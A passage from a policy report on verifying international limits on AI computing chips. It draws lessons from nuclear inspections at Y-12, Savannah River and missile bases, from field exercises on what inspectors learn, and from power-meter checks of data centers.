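Coe and Vaynman's argument covers any secret an inspector might learn on a visit, including one in a neighboring building. Vaynman and Volpe rate the integration of a whole technology as high or low, so their ratings can't rank one data center against another. Neither study tested its theory on AI compute or on a commercial business that had moved onto weapons land. Both support keeping data centers away from weapons work, but by extension from cases in which states wanted to limit the weapons themselves.

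*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* points out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were and accepted that inspectors would work near secrets. They had little choice if they wanted to verify limits on those weapons, whereas a government can usually put a commercial data center somewhere less sensitive.

The two countries also began with less important weapons, inspecting intermediate-range missiles before long-range ones. An AI agreement could similarly begin with Paducah, where visitors would probably see little of military value, and add Savannah River once both sides knew from the early visits how much inspectors learn.

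## What happened when inspectors sought entry to nuclear and military sites

International inspectors already visit Savannah River to check surplus weapons plutonium in the K-Area vault, one of the most closely guarded buildings on the site. Other inspectors worked for almost 15 years inside Y-12, the Tennessee plant that makes uranium parts for warheads. American and Russian officers spent decades visiting each other's missile bases, though Russia eventually closed its bases to the Americans. Iraq, North Korea and Iran refused inspectors entry to places they called presidential or military.

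### A uranium store inside a working weapons plant

On September 27, 1993, President Bill Clinton offered to put nuclear material that the United States no longer needed for weapons under IAEA safeguards. Y-12 received the first inspectors. *Lessons Learned in Implementing IAEA Safeguards on U.S. Excess Fissile Materials* (Whitaker, 1997) describes the preparations from inside the plant. Clinton had made the offer before anyone had chosen the material or the building. The surplus uranium was stored among uranium that the plant still needed, and nobody had budgeted for separating the two. Much of the work at Y-12 had direct national security significance, so the managers had to find a storeroom that they could isolate from the rest of the plant.

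The storeroom was in the middle of the Y-12 plant. According to the *Global Fissile Material Report 2007*, it held 10 metric tons of weapon-grade uranium, which is enough for several hundred bombs. The Energy Department showed the plant to IAEA officials within two months of Clinton's speech, and in April 1994 it told Y-12 to go ahead. The government declared the storeroom eligible on September 5, and the IAEA selected it three days later. By September 16, inspectors had verified the storeroom's design and its opening stock.

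The inspectors had to measure the uranium, so Y-12 installed instruments and a glove box (a sealed cabinet with built-in gloves for handling dangerous material) in an adjacent area. The inspectors therefore did not need a laboratory elsewhere in the plant. The IAEA used its own surveillance to detect whether anyone had moved the uranium between visits. The plant had to train escorts and process the IAEA's equipment through security. Whitaker recommends holding mock inspections beforehand to find out which badges and courses the visitors will need.

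Most of this effort went into separating surplus material from secret work after years of keeping them together. A commercial data center on leased land would avoid that problem as long as its chips and the government's stayed in different buildings. If the tenant later took on weapons calculations in one of its halls, it would face the same problem as Y-12.

### Plutonium at Savannah River

The IAEA first inspected surplus plutonium in December 1994 at Hanford, a former production site in Washington State, according to *Implementation of International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) safeguards*. Inspections followed in 1995 at Rocky Flats, a closed plant near Denver that had made plutonium parts for warheads. Together, the two sites had about 2 tons of plutonium under safeguards. When the Department of Energy cleared out Rocky Flats, it moved the plant's safeguarded plutonium to K-Area, where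 IAEA inspections began in 2003.

K-Area occupies an old reactor building that once made plutonium and tritium. *Cost Effective Measures for Meeting International Atomic Energy Agency Requirements* (Smith and Ferris, 2000) describes the plan to turn it into a store for about 3,000 drums, each holding roughly 4.4 kilograms of plutonium. Walls and security doors would divide the store into four zones, but all four could count as one material access area, the strictest kind of security area. Staff would weigh each arriving drum, read its bar code and attach a seal that reports tampering by radio. They would then measure its neutrons and gamma rays to work out how much plutonium it held. IAEA inspectors would check the records, seals and monitoring equipment, and could lock the staff out of shared instruments while verifying the stock.

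The plan's one serious difficulty was that the IAEA normally takes small samples for laboratory analysis, but safety rules prohibited anyone from opening the drums in K-Area. The department could send a drum to another building to be opened, but that building might not be on the list of eligible facilities. The planners proposed to combine seals with video cameras, so that one would still work if the other failed. Inspectors at a data center might have to accept a similar substitute if opening a server would expose a customer's secrets.

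The department also benefited from the inspections because its rules let it count the IAEA's checks toward its domestic accounting. A company with 700,000 chips needs an accurate inventory anyway, and its owners and insurers might value an outside count.

White-Horton and Lane report in *IAEA Domestic Inspections in the US* that by about 2017 the IAEA had carried out more than 600 inspections at five facilities holding surplus weapons material. The agency sends the dates and the inspectors' names in advance. Staff at Oak Ridge National Laboratory then alert the site and confirm that each inspector has approval to work in the United States and a current background check. Savannah River therefore already has a routine for admitting outsiders, even though the NNSA limited its 2026 contractor tour to US citizens. The Department of Energy could adapt that routine for Chinese inspectors.

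The inspections at K-Area appear to be continuing. Savannah River Site's *K Area Complex* describes K-Area as the only facility in the US nuclear security enterprise that hosts IAEA safeguards. The department also wants to dilute up to 40 tons of plutonium at Savannah River and bury it in New Mexico. *Declarations, Verification, and Disposition Tracking* (Allender, Maxted and Gardner, 2024) reports that in May 2024 the department was negotiating with the IAEA over how to check the diluted material.

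### What the United States kept closed

The surplus was more than 200 tons of plutonium and highly enriched uranium, and the United States initially placed only 12 tons under safeguards. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Efforts to place excess military fissile materials under international controls* (1998) lists the form of each batch. The uranium inspectors saw at Y-12 was metal in "non-sensitive forms," and the plutonium at Hanford and Rocky Flats was also in unclassified forms. Another 33 tons of plutonium was mostly in warhead cores, called pits, and other weapon components. Ordinary inspections would have revealed the classified shape and composition of these parts, and therefore how the weapons worked.

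The Trilateral Initiative between the United States, Russia and the IAEA aimed to let inspectors confirm that weapons material was present without learning secret details. They drafted a model agreement, but the initiative ended in 2002 before any such agreement took effect. Most of the roughly 49 tons of plutonium that the United States reports as civilian is still in weapons parts or has other classified features, according to *Countries: United States*. Only 3 tons, all at Savannah River, are under IAEA safeguards.

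Under the same legal agreement, the United States let inspectors into a working weapons plant to see material that was no longer secret, but kept them away from secret parts wherever it stored them. The secrecy of the item seems to have mattered more than the secrecy of the site. This is encouraging for a chip count at Savannah River, because the H100 is a commercial product that anyone can look up. Checking what the chips had computed would be much more like inspecting secret weapon parts such as pits.

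### How the American inspections ended

Inspections at Hanford ended because the department moved the plutonium to K-Area. The IAEA made its last visit to Hanford in September 2007.

Y-12's last inspection took place on April 15, 2009. The IAEA dropped the storeroom from its selection that year, and in 2010 the United States used its right to remove the facility from the list. White-Horton and Lane give no reason. An earlier Pentagon account, DTIRP's *U.S.-IAEA Safeguards Agreement*, said inspections were expected to end in 2005 after the uranium moved to Savannah River, but they continued for four more years.

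The *Global Fissile Material Report 2007* offers a more likely explanation. The Bush administration had proposed moving the 10 tons into the reserve for naval reactors and diluting 17.4 tons of less enriched uranium for reactor fuel in its place. If this swap went ahead, inspectors lost access because the United States had found a new military use for the uranium they were checking. Using it to fuel submarines would not have broken Clinton's 1995 promise that the surplus would never again go into a nuclear weapon.

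If a data hall closed to inspectors in the same way because its tenant had signed a defense contract, its chips would still count toward a cap. The agreement would need a rule that keeps those chips in the declaration after the inspectors leave.

### Russian and American officers on missile bases

US-Soviet and US-Russian inspections are a closer precedent than IAEA inspections for Chinese officials at an American data center, because the inspectors worked for a rival government. The INF Treaty, which took effect in 1988, banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers. Each side gave the other a list of its missile bases and support facilities, the number of missiles at each, and a diagram of each site.

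Within the boundary marked on the diagrams, inspectors could search buildings, vehicles and containers large enough to hold a banned missile or one of its stages. They could not open filing cabinets or search the rest of a military district. An AI agreement could set a similar boundary around a leased tract at Savannah River. A size rule would be less useful, though, because a server with eight H100s fits in a cupboard. Measuring power use, as suggested earlier for locked rooms, would be a better test.

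START I extended inspections to long-range missiles, submarines and bombers in 1994. New START replaced it in 2011 with simpler procedures and allowed each side 18 inspections a year. A team named the base it wanted to visit only after landing in the other country. The host then had to stop moving missiles at the base, so it had little time to hide anything.

At a base for land-based missiles, the hosts told the inspectors how many warheads each missile carried, and the inspectors chose one missile to check. The hosts opened the top of the missile and covered each warhead separately, so the inspectors could count the warheads without learning their shape. If the hosts said an object was not nuclear, the inspectors could check it with a radiation detector. The State Department counted 328 inspections by the two sides under New START.

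The count revealed how many warheads were on one missile, which the other side had a right to know, and little else about them. Washington and Moscow approved each other's inspectors in advance. Letting inspectors pick a base by surprise would be harder under an AI agreement if the host needed days to clear Chinese visitors for a weapons site.

New START inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic. Russia refused to resume them in August 2022, complaining that Western sanctions kept its own inspectors from traveling. President Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty in February 2023, a few weeks after Ukrainian drones attacked a base for Russian nuclear bombers. He accused the West of helping with such attacks and called it absurd to let Americans inspect Russian bases in those circumstances. Russia also wanted to put pressure on Washington over its support for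 Ukraine, so fear of spying may not have been its only reason. The treaty expired in February 2026 without any further inspections.

### Iraq's presidential sites

After Iraq lost the 1991 Gulf War, it no longer had the right to refuse inspectors. The UN Security Council ordered it to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. IAEA inspectors and a new UN body, the Special Commission (UNSCOM), could search anywhere they chose. They had good reason to look beyond the declared sites because Iraq had done secret work near safeguarded facilities, as the Office of Technology Assessment's *Nuclear Safeguards and the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1995) describes.

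In late 1997 Iraq refused to open what it called presidential sites, arguing that searches there would violate its sovereignty and dignity. The United States and Britain threatened to bomb Iraq. UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan flew to Baghdad and signed a memorandum with Deputy Prime Minister Tariq Aziz on February 23, 1998. It covered eight sites, which contained more than 1,000 buildings. UN surveyors had mapped the sites' boundaries. Iraq promised unrestricted access, and the UN agreed that senior diplomats would accompany the inspectors at these sites.

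The inspectors entered all eight sites in late March and early April. They found no banned weapons, but many of the buildings held few documents or computers. Iraqi officials said they had emptied the buildings because they expected an attack. The explanation was plausible after months of threats, but the inspectors could not tell what the Iraqis had taken away.

A delay of several months would harm an AI inspection in a similar way. Server racks are harder to move than papers, and the trucks might show up in satellite images, but a determined host could empty a data hall in that time. An agreement that gave the host time to negotiate would therefore need exit checks like those in the MIRI draft.

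The memorandum broke down before the end of the year, as Iraq stopped cooperating with inspections in stages between August and October 1998. The United States and Britain bombed Iraq in December. Early in 1999, American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used UNSCOM's work to eavesdrop on Iraqi leaders. After the 2003 invasion, American investigators concluded that Iraq had destroyed its stocks of banned weapons years before. Saddam Hussein had obstructed the inspectors even though he had few weapons left to hide. Refusing inspection is therefore weak evidence of cheating when the host also has reason to fear spies.

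North Korea made a similar argument about military secrecy. In 1992 the IAEA found evidence that North Korea had concealed how much nuclear material it had produced. The next year the agency asked to inspect two places at the Yongbyon nuclear complex that it suspected of holding waste that could confirm this. North Korea replied that they were military sites, and in March 1993 it announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The IAEA never got the access it requested. If a government could exempt a building just by calling it military, inspectors would be most likely to lose access to the buildings they most wanted to see.

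### Iran and the Parchin military complex

Iran's longest dispute over a military site concerned Parchin, a complex southeast of Tehran where Iran makes and tests explosives. Iran let IAEA inspectors in twice in 2005. They chose buildings within agreed areas, took samples and found no sign of nuclear material. In 2011, the IAEA reported that Iran might have tested explosives for a bomb in a large steel chamber at Parchin, in a building that the inspectors had not visited.

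The agency asked in early 2012 to see that building. Iran refused for more than three years, during which satellite images showed it demolishing nearby structures and scraping away soil. The two sides reached a compromise in September 2015, after Iran signed its nuclear deal with six powers. Iranian technicians took samples themselves under IAEA monitoring, and the agency's head, Yukiya Amano, then walked through the building, which was empty.

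The samples contained two particles of processed uranium, too few to prove that Iran had done nuclear work there. The IAEA concluded in December 2015 that Iran's alterations had seriously undermined the agency's ability to check the site, and its board closed the inquiry later that month. Satellite images had easily revealed the building work, but they couldn't show what had happened in the building ten years earlier. Satellites would have the same weakness at a data center, where they could confirm that the building was still there but not what its chips had been used to train.

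Israel bombed Parchin in October 2024. Iran's dispute with the IAEA has since spread to enrichment plants that inspectors used to visit regularly. Israel and the United States bombed those plants in June 2025, and Iran has not let inspectors return, Murphy reported on November 19 in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (2026). Iran has also declared another enrichment plant, at Isfahan, but has not let anyone inspect it, so the declaration has done little to reassure other governments. The IAEA is "increasingly concerned" about that plant, according to *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (Reuters, 2026).

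Iran gives two reasons for keeping inspectors out. Its atomic energy chief, Mohammad Eslami, said in August that no approved procedure existed for inspecting nuclear plants damaged in war, according to *Iran blocks IAEA inspections of attacked nuclear sites until new protocol established* (2026) from Press TV, the Iranian state broadcaster. In November, Iran told the IAEA that talks about monitoring could not proceed while it faced military threats, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). The United States and Israel had attacked Iran again on February 28, during negotiations over its nuclear program.

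The IAEA acknowledged in a June report that the attacks had created an unprecedented situation, but insisted it needed to resume its checks without delay, according to AFP's *Iran denounces 'political pressure' from UN nuclear watchdog*. Iran has reason to fear that a new inspection report could help someone choose targets, but the longer it keeps inspectors out, the less anyone knows about its enriched uranium.

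### Why some sites opened and others stayed closed

The table compares the cases on four features that might explain the difference.

| Site | Terms agreed in advance | Secrecy of the inspected item | Inspections of both sides | Who chose the place | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Y-12 and K-Area | Yes | Low | No | The host | Years of routine visits |
| Missile and bomber bases | Yes | High for warhead design, low for numbers | Yes | Inspectors, from a declared list | Routine visits until 2020 |
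| Iraq's presidential sites | Only after a crisis | High | No | Inspectors | One round of visits to largely emptied buildings |
| Parchin | Only for the 2005 and 2015 visits | High | No | Inspectors | Two visits, then years of refusal |

Agreed terms seem to help, since inspectors got regular access only where both sides had settled the details first. But hosts willing to open a site are also more likely to agree on terms, so the terms may be a sign of willingness rather than its cause. Four yes-or-no features can combine in 16 ways, and these cases cover only a few. They don't show, for example, whether the United States would have admitted inspectors to a place it hadn't chosen if it had no right to inspect anything in return.

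Changes at a single site are better evidence because more conditions stay the same. New START had the same terms, covers and equal rights in 2023 as in 2011, yet Russia closed its bases to inspectors. Iran had admitted inspectors to its enrichment plants for years before it shut them out. In both cases, the host had recently suffered attacks that it blamed on the countries demanding inspections or their partners. Fear of attack therefore explains the refusals at least as well as any of the four features in the table. Coe and Vaynman's theory predicts this, because information from an inspection is more dangerous to a host that expects war.

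An AI agreement that relied on the threat of bombing data centers, as the MIRI draft does as a last resort, could make hosts less willing to admit the inspectors the agreement needs. The problem would be worst at Savannah River, where a list of buildings, power lines and cooling pipes could also help an enemy plan an attack on the weapons complex.

Trade has opened some sites too. China had only three facilities under IAEA safeguards in 2005, and two of them, an enrichment plant and a power reactor, were safeguarded because of contracts with foreign suppliers, according to the *Global Fissile Material Report 2007*. Japan's agreements with France and Britain required the IAEA to monitor Japanese plutonium at French and British reprocessing plants. The United States might try to attach inspections to sales of Nvidia chips to China, although this leverage will shrink as China makes more of its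 own chips. China has no comparable leverage over Savannah River, since the NNSA restricts foreign ownership there and the chips will probably come from an American company.

### What the nuclear record can teach about AI chips

In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Stanford researcher Mauricio Baker is cautiously optimistic about applying this history to AI. He reviewed agreements against the spread of nuclear weapons, US-Russian limits on missiles and warheads, and bans on nuclear tests. The strongest verification system for each kind of agreement had no known major failures and detected the few known attempts at serious violations. Undiscovered violations would not appear in this record, so the true success rate could be lower.

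Weaker inspection systems failed more often. The IAEA's older safeguards focused on declared facilities and repeatedly missed secret ones. Inspectors could miss a breach of a chip cap in a similar way under the eligible-list draft.

Baker recommends starting with a limited system that governments can expand quickly later. The IAEA developed this way. Its first inspections in the United States, in 1962, covered three research reactors and one power reactor, and in 1994 its staff were measuring weapon-grade uranium at Y-12. Baker's rough calculations suggest that inspecting large data centers would cost about the same as existing nuclear safeguards, or less.

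This optimism depends on technology that researchers still have to develop. Baker assumes that an agreement would cover only large training projects on specialized chips, and that devices on the chips could check the work without exposing private data. Without such devices, inspectors would have to use methods closer to those at K-Area, which suit plutonium much better than computers.

The material at K-Area hardly changes between visits. A sealed drum can stay on its pallet for years, and an inspector can check it by reading the seal and reviewing the video. The 1-gigawatt data center from the earlier example would have 87,500 servers, about 29 times the number of drums planned for K-Area, and technicians would constantly be opening servers for repairs. Each quarter, if 1 percent of the chips failed, the operator might have to break the seals on as many as 8 percent of the servers.

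The larger difference is that a state must take plutonium out of its sealed drum to make a bomb, but it can misuse chips without moving them. Inspectors could find every seal intact and every serial number correct at a data center that had trained a banned model since their last visit.

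## Field exercises that measured what inspectors learn

Records of real inspections seldom show which secrets the visitors learned, because the host doesn't know and the visitors won't say. The organizers of a field exercise know which secrets there are to find and can question both sides afterwards. The United States ran the most thorough such exercise in 1967 at four nuclear weapons plants, including Paducah and Oak Ridge. At the lowest level of access, most of the secrets that leaked came from the plants' tools and containers, and very few from the weapons. This result is encouraging for a data center on a weapons site, because a host can hide tools and containers before visitors arrive.

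### Field Test 34

In 1965 the United States proposed that it and the Soviet Union each destroy a large number of nuclear weapons and give up the uranium for peaceful use. American officials needed to know whether Soviet inspectors could confirm the destruction without learning how the weapons worked. Project Cloud Gap, which the Defense Department and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency had set up in 1963 to test arms control methods, was assigned to find out, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Project CLOUD GAP*. A memo in the U.S. Atomic Energy Commission's *Project Cloud Gap* (1967) records that staff at the commission, which owned the plants, doubted the trial would be useful.

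The final report, the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's *Demonstrated Destruction of Nuclear Weapons* (1969), confirms that both Paducah and Oak Ridge took part. From June to October 1967, workers dismantled weapons at Pantex in Texas, recovered plutonium at Rocky Flats and uranium at Y-12 in Oak Ridge, and melted down or buried other parts at Paducah, the test's headquarters.

The organizers used 40 real weapons due for retirement and 32 fakes, divided into four identical batches. The 26 inspectors were American military officers with ten days of training. They worked in teams of two or four to decide which weapons were real, while specialists from the Atomic Energy Commission listed every classified fact that came into view. The plants screened off unrelated work but did not try to hide secrets about the test weapons.

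The table shows the results at four levels of access. The last column is the agency's estimate of how many items would leak in a plant built for such visits.

| What inspectors could do | Weapons judged correctly | Fakes detected | Classified items exposed | Estimate for a special plant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measure and examine the outside | 48% | 3% | 34 | 1 |
| Also look through access doors and use Geiger counters | 68% | 40% | 41 | 3 |
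| Also take photographs and identify radioactive materials | 75% | 53% | 60 | 5 |
| Also study X-ray images | 80% | 62% | 112 | 59 |

The counts include repeats. The 112 items at the highest level were 60 different facts, some of which inspectors could learn in several ways.

Inspectors who saw only the outside of the weapons judged them less accurately than if they had called every one real. That guess would have been right 56 percent of the time, because ten of the 18 weapons in each batch were real. Inspectors with the second level of access detected 40 percent of the fakes, up from 3 percent, and saw only seven more classified items. The X-rays were a much worse tradeoff, because they raised the detection rate by 9 percentage points and exposed 52 more classified items.

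The agency also asked experts to score how valuable each level's information would be to a foreign country. The scores averaged 27 for the third level and 97 with X-rays. Watching the whole disassembly, which the field test did not include, scored 445. In a later paper exercise, only that level of access let every team identify every weapon correctly. These figures come closer to measuring the two access levels in Coe and Vaynman's theory than anything in the negotiations they studied.

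### Where the secrets leaked

At the lowest level of access, 21 of the 34 exposed items came from walking through the plants, and only two from examining the weapons. Tools made to fit a particular weapon revealed its dimensions. Empty shipping containers, though unclassified on their own, revealed the size of the nuclear parts they had held. One team also picked up a speck of radioactive material in a work area, and laboratory analysis of it revealed another secret.

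The walk through Y-12 exposed 12 items, while the one at Paducah exposed none, even though the Paducah warehouse also held many bomb parts unrelated to the test. The organizers had hidden those parts behind opaque floor-to-ceiling plastic sheets. This is only one case, but it is direct evidence that a simple screen can protect secrets a few feet from an inspector. Protecting secrets at Savannah River with a fence between the leased tract and the weapons work would be easier.

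The test also turned up a possible complication for Paducah, because the plant buried classified weapon parts next to the foundry that the inspectors visited. If those parts are still there, an official could cite them, as well as the old equipment awaiting demolition, as a reason to keep inspectors out, even though a chip inspector would not need to dig.

The estimates for a special plant assume that the host would clean the rooms, use the same tools for all weapons, cover revealing features and blend the nuclear material. These measures would prevent nearly all the leaks except those from the X-rays, which show the inside of the weapon. A chip count resembles the lower levels of access because the secrets are in the surroundings. However, the agency estimated the reduction in leaks without testing it. Its inspectors recorded only 56 percent of the classified items in view, and trained foreign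 specialists might have noticed more.

### How easily the host could deceive inspectors

Plant staff also tried to mislead inspectors about the quality of the recovered uranium and plutonium. They secretly interfered with 187 of the 504 steps in the laboratory analyses. The inspectors detected seven of these attempts, or about 4 percent, mostly because equipment broke down or a technician made a mistake. A team of three professional scientists from the company that ran Y-12 detected none of the 12 attempts made against it.

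The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency concluded that inspectors needed complete control of the laboratory. Inspectors who relied on a data center's own software would lack comparable control.

The inspectors also tried to check that the weight of the weapons matched the weight of everything that came out of them. One team's figures were off by 800 pounds, which was about 3 percent of the batch but 93 percent of the weight of the nuclear material recovered. Similarly, a 3 percent error in the power reading of a 1-gigawatt data center would equal the power needed to run about 21,000 H100s. Counting individual chips avoids this problem.

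### British and Norwegian exercises

Britain and Norway began a joint research program in 2007 to study how a country without nuclear weapons could help verify their destruction. In the first exercises, they swapped roles to protect real weapons secrets. Norwegians played the hosts at a mock weapons laboratory in Norway, and British experts played inspectors from a country without nuclear weapons. The mock bomb contained radioactive cobalt instead of plutonium.

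During the main visit in June 2009, the inspectors followed the bomb through several days of dismantlement. The hosts took away the inspectors' phones and watches, escorted them, covered sensitive objects, and supplied all the notebooks and instruments for the secure area. The inspectors marked the seals with glitter, whose random pattern is hard to copy, and compared photographs to see whether anyone had replaced a seal. This worked well but took a long time, and some seals peeled off the painted walls. Sealing 87,500 servers this way would be impractical.

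The UK-Norway Initiative's *The United Kingdom-Norway initiative* (2010) reports that the inspectors were highly confident they had tracked the same object throughout, and that the hosts believed they had protected their secrets. These beliefs are weaker evidence than the scores from Field Test 34. The hosts are not reported to have tried to cheat, so the inspectors' confidence was never tested. The hosts' secrets were also less secure than the hosts believed, because inspectors sometimes outnumbered their escorts and could have taken measurements unsupervised.

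The inspectors could not prove that the object had been a bomb. Researchers call this the initialization problem. It is much less serious for chips, because an inspector can buy an H100 and compare it with the one in the rack.

### A less helpful host

The two countries repeated part of the exercise in December 2010 at a site of Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment, which makes the country's warheads. This time the Norwegians inspected and the British hosted. The exercise used a low-security building with extra checkpoints to imitate a weapons plant. The planners told the hosts to put security first and to respond to requests without volunteering help.

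The hosts refused to provide maps or describe how the weapon containers were built, and they banned satellite navigation readings, even by their own staff. Inspectors could enter four at a time for no more than 75 minutes. They spent much of that time changing into protective clothing because the two sides had not agreed whether "the facility" meant the room or the whole building. The inspectors saw the container and checked its seal, but they could not work out how someone might remove material unseen. The UK-Norway Initiative's *The United Kingdom* (2012) reports that they completed their tasks but had little confidence in the results.

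The same limits would badly weaken a chip count. At the pace of the earlier example, two 75-minute visits by four people would cover 60 servers instead of 300. If 1 percent of the servers were wrong, the chance of finding at least one wrong server would fall from 95 to 45 percent. The hosts based their time limit partly on rules for explosives and radiation, which would not apply inside a data hall. But they also liked short visits because they were easier to control, and a reluctant landlord at Savannah River might too. The parties would also have to agree in advance to the satellite reading that would show inspectors they had reached the right building.

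The effect of the hosts' attitude is uncertain because there were only two visits, and the people, buildings and tasks all differed, though the direction of the effect is not surprising. The United States and Britain also ran a joint exercise in 2010 and 2011. Both played nuclear-armed countries and negotiated the equipment and procedures before a visit, according to Hauck and Russell (2016), in *Review of the U.S.-U.K. Warhead Monitored Dismantlement Exercise*. The Federation of American Scientists' *Human Factors in Verifying Warhead Dismantlement* concludes that confidence in an inspection is easy to disrupt.

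British and Norwegian researchers concluded in *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015) that foreigners could enter sensitive sites without compromising national security. They added that visits arranged at short notice, such as challenge inspections, would probably be of little value because a cautious host would restrict them heavily. The MIRI draft's 24-hour deadline would work better at a weapons site if the two governments had already agreed on routes, covers and escorts for it.

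### How an information barrier works

An information barrier is a measuring system that shows inspectors only an agreed yes-or-no answer. The experts of the Trilateral Initiative, which began in 1996, developed one for secret forms of plutonium. Shea, who ran the IAEA's office for the project, recalls in *The Trilateral Initiative* that the experts first looked for an instrument that could measure freely without picking up any secrets, but found none. They decided instead to put ordinary plutonium detectors behind a barrier.

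Langner, Hsue and colleagues (2001), in *Attribute Verification Systems with Information Barriers for Classified Forms of Plutonium*, describe the design. A measurement goes as follows:

1. The host places a closed container in a shielded chamber, so the inspectors never see the object.
2. One detector records gamma rays, whose energies reveal whether plutonium is present and which isotopes it contains. Another counts neutrons, which help to determine its mass.
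3. A simple computer checks whether there is plutonium, whether it has less than one part plutonium-240 to ten parts plutonium-239 (as weapons material does), and whether its mass is above an agreed minimum.
4. A one-way connection carries only the three answers to the display, which shows a green light for yes and a red one for no.
5. The readings stay in memory that empties when the power goes off. If anyone opens the system during a secret measurement, a separate device cuts the power.

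Suppose the minimum is 2 kilograms and the container holds 3.2. The inspectors see a green light and learn only that the mass is above 2 kilograms. The minimum has to stay fixed, because if inspectors could change it between measurements, ten well-chosen minimums would narrow the secret mass from a range of 10 kilograms to one of about 10 grams.

### Why both sides must trust the box

The host worries that the box might store or transmit the readings, while the inspectors worry that it might show green regardless of what is inside. Both sides want to be the last to examine the equipment, but only one can be.

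*Verification Is Possible* (Mayhew 2021) explains how this complicated the Trilateral Initiative. If the IAEA supplied the box, American or Russian security officials would examine it by methods they would not disclose. The IAEA would then have to make sure the officials hadn't altered it. If the officials rejected the box, they might refuse to explain why or to return it. The three parties agreed that they would have to design, build and test the equipment together, but the initiative ended before they had settled the matter.

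One partial remedy is an open mode, in which inspectors can test the system on unclassified plutonium and see all the data. The detectors work the same way in both modes, so a correct result in open mode is evidence that measurements in secure mode are correct too, but not proof, because unclassified samples may differ greatly from the weapons material. Two American prototypes also developed intermittent faults that appeared only in secure mode, when nobody could see the diagnostic information, and in an inspection such a fault could look like cheating.

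Another remedy is for inspectors to choose at random from several identical parts, use some and take others home to dismantle. The Norwegian inspectors tried this with seals in 2010. It gave both sides some confidence, but the inspectors lost sight of the seals on the way into the building.

American and Russian scientists kept working on a prototype after the initiative ended and tested it as late as 2010. Russian security officials were satisfied with it, but the IAEA still had to do its own checks. Britain and Norway built a simpler, battery-powered box and tried it on real plutonium in Scotland in 2012, but three years later they still regarded it as a research tool. The technology can work in a laboratory, but no two rivals have yet relied on it for an agreement.

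Savannah River nearly became one of the first places to use the method. Shea writes that the parties had essentially agreed on arrangements for the K-Area vault and a Russian store at Mayak. They based their sampling plans on the informal assumption that a state could gain a strategic advantage by diverting about 1 percent of the monitored material. Under a national cap of 20 million H100-equivalents, 1 percent would be 200,000, less than a third of what a 1-gigawatt data center could hold. By that standard, omitting the Savannah River data center from a declaration would be a serious gap.

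Inspectors could count commercial chips without an information barrier, but they might need something similar to check a limit on training.

### Preparing a site for visitors

The Pentagon set up the Defense Treaty Inspection Readiness Program, or DTIRP, to prepare sites for inspectors. Its guidance on IAEA visits treats the loss of classified and commercial information as the main security concern. It recommends involving plant managers early, because they know the building and can suggest efficient ways to inspect it. Each selected plant also negotiates its own arrangements with the IAEA. The program is evidence that American officials consider preparation possible and worth paying for. The guidance gives no figures on how many secrets the program has protected, so the estimates from Field Test 34 remain the better guide to how much preparation might achieve.

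Preparing a site for inspectors takes time. The British and Norwegian researchers warned that a weapons plant might have to change its working procedures before inspectors arrived, and that domestic regulators might need to approve the changes. The lease at Savannah River is still under negotiation, so there is time to plan for this.

All these exercises concerned warheads or stand-ins for them, and there have been few because they take so much labor. Field Test 34 took 43 person-years, and NuDiVe, a 2022 mock inspection of a warhead's dismantlement, took thousands of working hours. No one appears to have published an account of a trial inspection of an AI data center in 2025 or 2026.

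A data center trial could copy the best features of the 1967 test. The organizers would plant a known number of errors in the register of chips, vary how much the inspectors could see, and have security staff list everything that came into view. Running the same trial at Paducah and at Savannah River would show how much the surroundings affect the results. The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency recommended that Americans rehearse any inspection at the actual plant before foreigners conducted it, and the NNSA could hold such a rehearsal with its own staff.

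## Methods for checking AI chips with little or no entry

If inspectors could check a data center from outside its fence, it would matter much less whose land it stood on. Nobody can yet verify a whole agreement that way. But some methods would reduce the number of visits or limit what visitors see, and a few would work almost as well at a restricted site like Savannah River as at an unrestricted one.

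*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates visits as ready to use now, but labor-intensive and unable to provide continuous monitoring.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six layers of checks: security features built into chips, taps on network cables, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. The paper argues that a full version of any one layer could verify compliance, and that several together would cover each other's weak points. At the time of writing, many of the devices had not been built or stress-tested. Researchers have since measured how well some of the sensors work, but the network taps are still mostly designs on paper.

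### Satellites and power meters

A host cannot keep satellites away, so a 1-gigawatt data center with its own gas plant would be as visible at Savannah River as anywhere else. Satellite images can show when construction starts, how large the halls are and how much cooling equipment stands beside them, but not which chips are inside or what the chips compute. Baker and colleagues treat the images as a less robust supplement to the six layers. A small classified hall might be harder to identify on a weapons site than in open country, because analysts would already expect large buildings with heavy power lines there.

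A meter on the supply line gives a better idea of how much the chips are doing, but a dishonest host can exploit its limits. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated how much hidden computing a host could pass off as honest work, using measurements from Nvidia A100 chips. The problem is that the energy an operation uses depends on the number format and on the numbers themselves. Even with the format fixed, one operation used anywhere from 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule). A host could run its declared work cheaply, let inspectors assume it was expensive, and spend the difference on something else:

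hidden operations ≤ (declared operations × energy saved on each + energy saved on idle equipment) ÷ energy per hidden operation

The least energy-intensive hidden operations used about 0.51 picojoules each, so saving 1.09 picojoules on a declared operation would free enough energy for two hidden ones. The hidden work must also fit into the time that the declared work leaves free. Under both limits, the meter could fail to detect hidden work equal to as much as 116 percent of the chip's capacity. The figure can exceed 100 percent because hidden work may use a faster number format than the declared work. This is a theoretical worst case, but Kimpson and colleagues hid 41 percent in a test.

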